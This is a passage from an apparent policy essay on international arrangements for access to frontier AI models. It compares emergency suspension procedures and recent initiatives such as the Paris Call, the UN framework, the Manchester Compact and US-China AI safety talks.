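An access body would have helped only the organizations under its contract. These might have included Glasswing's partners abroad, since they were known defenders with a clear purpose. But officials suspected one Korean partner of ties to China, so Washington would have had little reason to trust the body's list unless the body could investigate members' users itself.

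Joint custody would have protected member states best, provided the institution held the models. Anthropic had developed both models privately and released them three days before the order. A rule requiring companies to deposit models with the institution would have had to apply before release, and the American government would have had to impose it on its own companies.

Under any design, states would need an emergency procedure, because a committee that takes six weeks to meet would respond too late to a jailbreak that already works. They could let the host state suspend a model at once, require it to show its evidence to other members within 72 hours, and end the suspension unless a majority voted to continue it. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, so under this procedure members would have voted by the evening of June 15.

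By then, testers in several countries could have tried Amazon's prompts on other models. If they had found, as Anthropic later did, that weaker models could identify the same flaws, members might have restored Fable 5 in three days instead of 18. Members might also have kept it offline for fear of a worse bypass. If the United States had relied on secret intelligence, it might have refused to share it with the whole group. Even so, foreign users would have known who was deciding and when to expect an answer.

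### What states have agreed or proposed

No public text from the autumn of 2026 creates any of the four designs. The nearest is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it when it came out on September 21. The first list included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. They also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI."

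The later initiatives also have more to say about safety than about access.

| Initiative | Main subject | Closest point to model transfers or access |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 9 | Evaluation, accountability and incident reports | Sharing evaluation methods and results across regions |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 23 | A global framework for AI risk within a year | Shared regional pools of chips, which participants at the same summit proposed |
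| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors" |
| US-China talks, September and November | A safety channel and human involvement in military decisions | No public commitment |

Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, drawing on a Canadian statement, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the states behind the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, probably because the declaration was open to new signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, while Google and Meta appear on neither list.

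The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and better sharing of information about serious incidents, all of which a certification system would need. The text has no clause on export licenses, transfers of weights or continued service for foreign users. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control. These may improve safety, but they would also make a future cutoff easier, and nobody promised to warn customers first. Governments recognized a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders, which seems to mean damage caused by a model rather than by losing access to one.

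The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, since the text has no penalties. But a future agreement on transfers could build on one sentence, in which the developers acknowledged the risk that users remove a model's safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

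At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should also agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

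In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. A regional pool could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so members would still have a model if they lost access to hosted ones. They would not get the strongest closed models, however, and would still need licenses for any American chips that BIS controls.

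Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on the Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people stay in control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. The fourth aim includes keeping AI away from bad actors, which could one day justify a rule on transfers, but the announcement does not propose one. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That could matter because in June foreign governments had no agreed way to get an independent view of the evidence against Fable 5. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

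Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs the support of the United States and China. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Trump opposed global rules, while Xi wanted the two countries to work together on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

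Neither commitment covers who may buy or use a model. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. A supplier group that included both countries would have to address those disputes first. The safety channel could be useful sooner for narrower purposes, such as warning the other government about a dangerous jailbreak before criminals find it. That would not require either side to license a model to the other.
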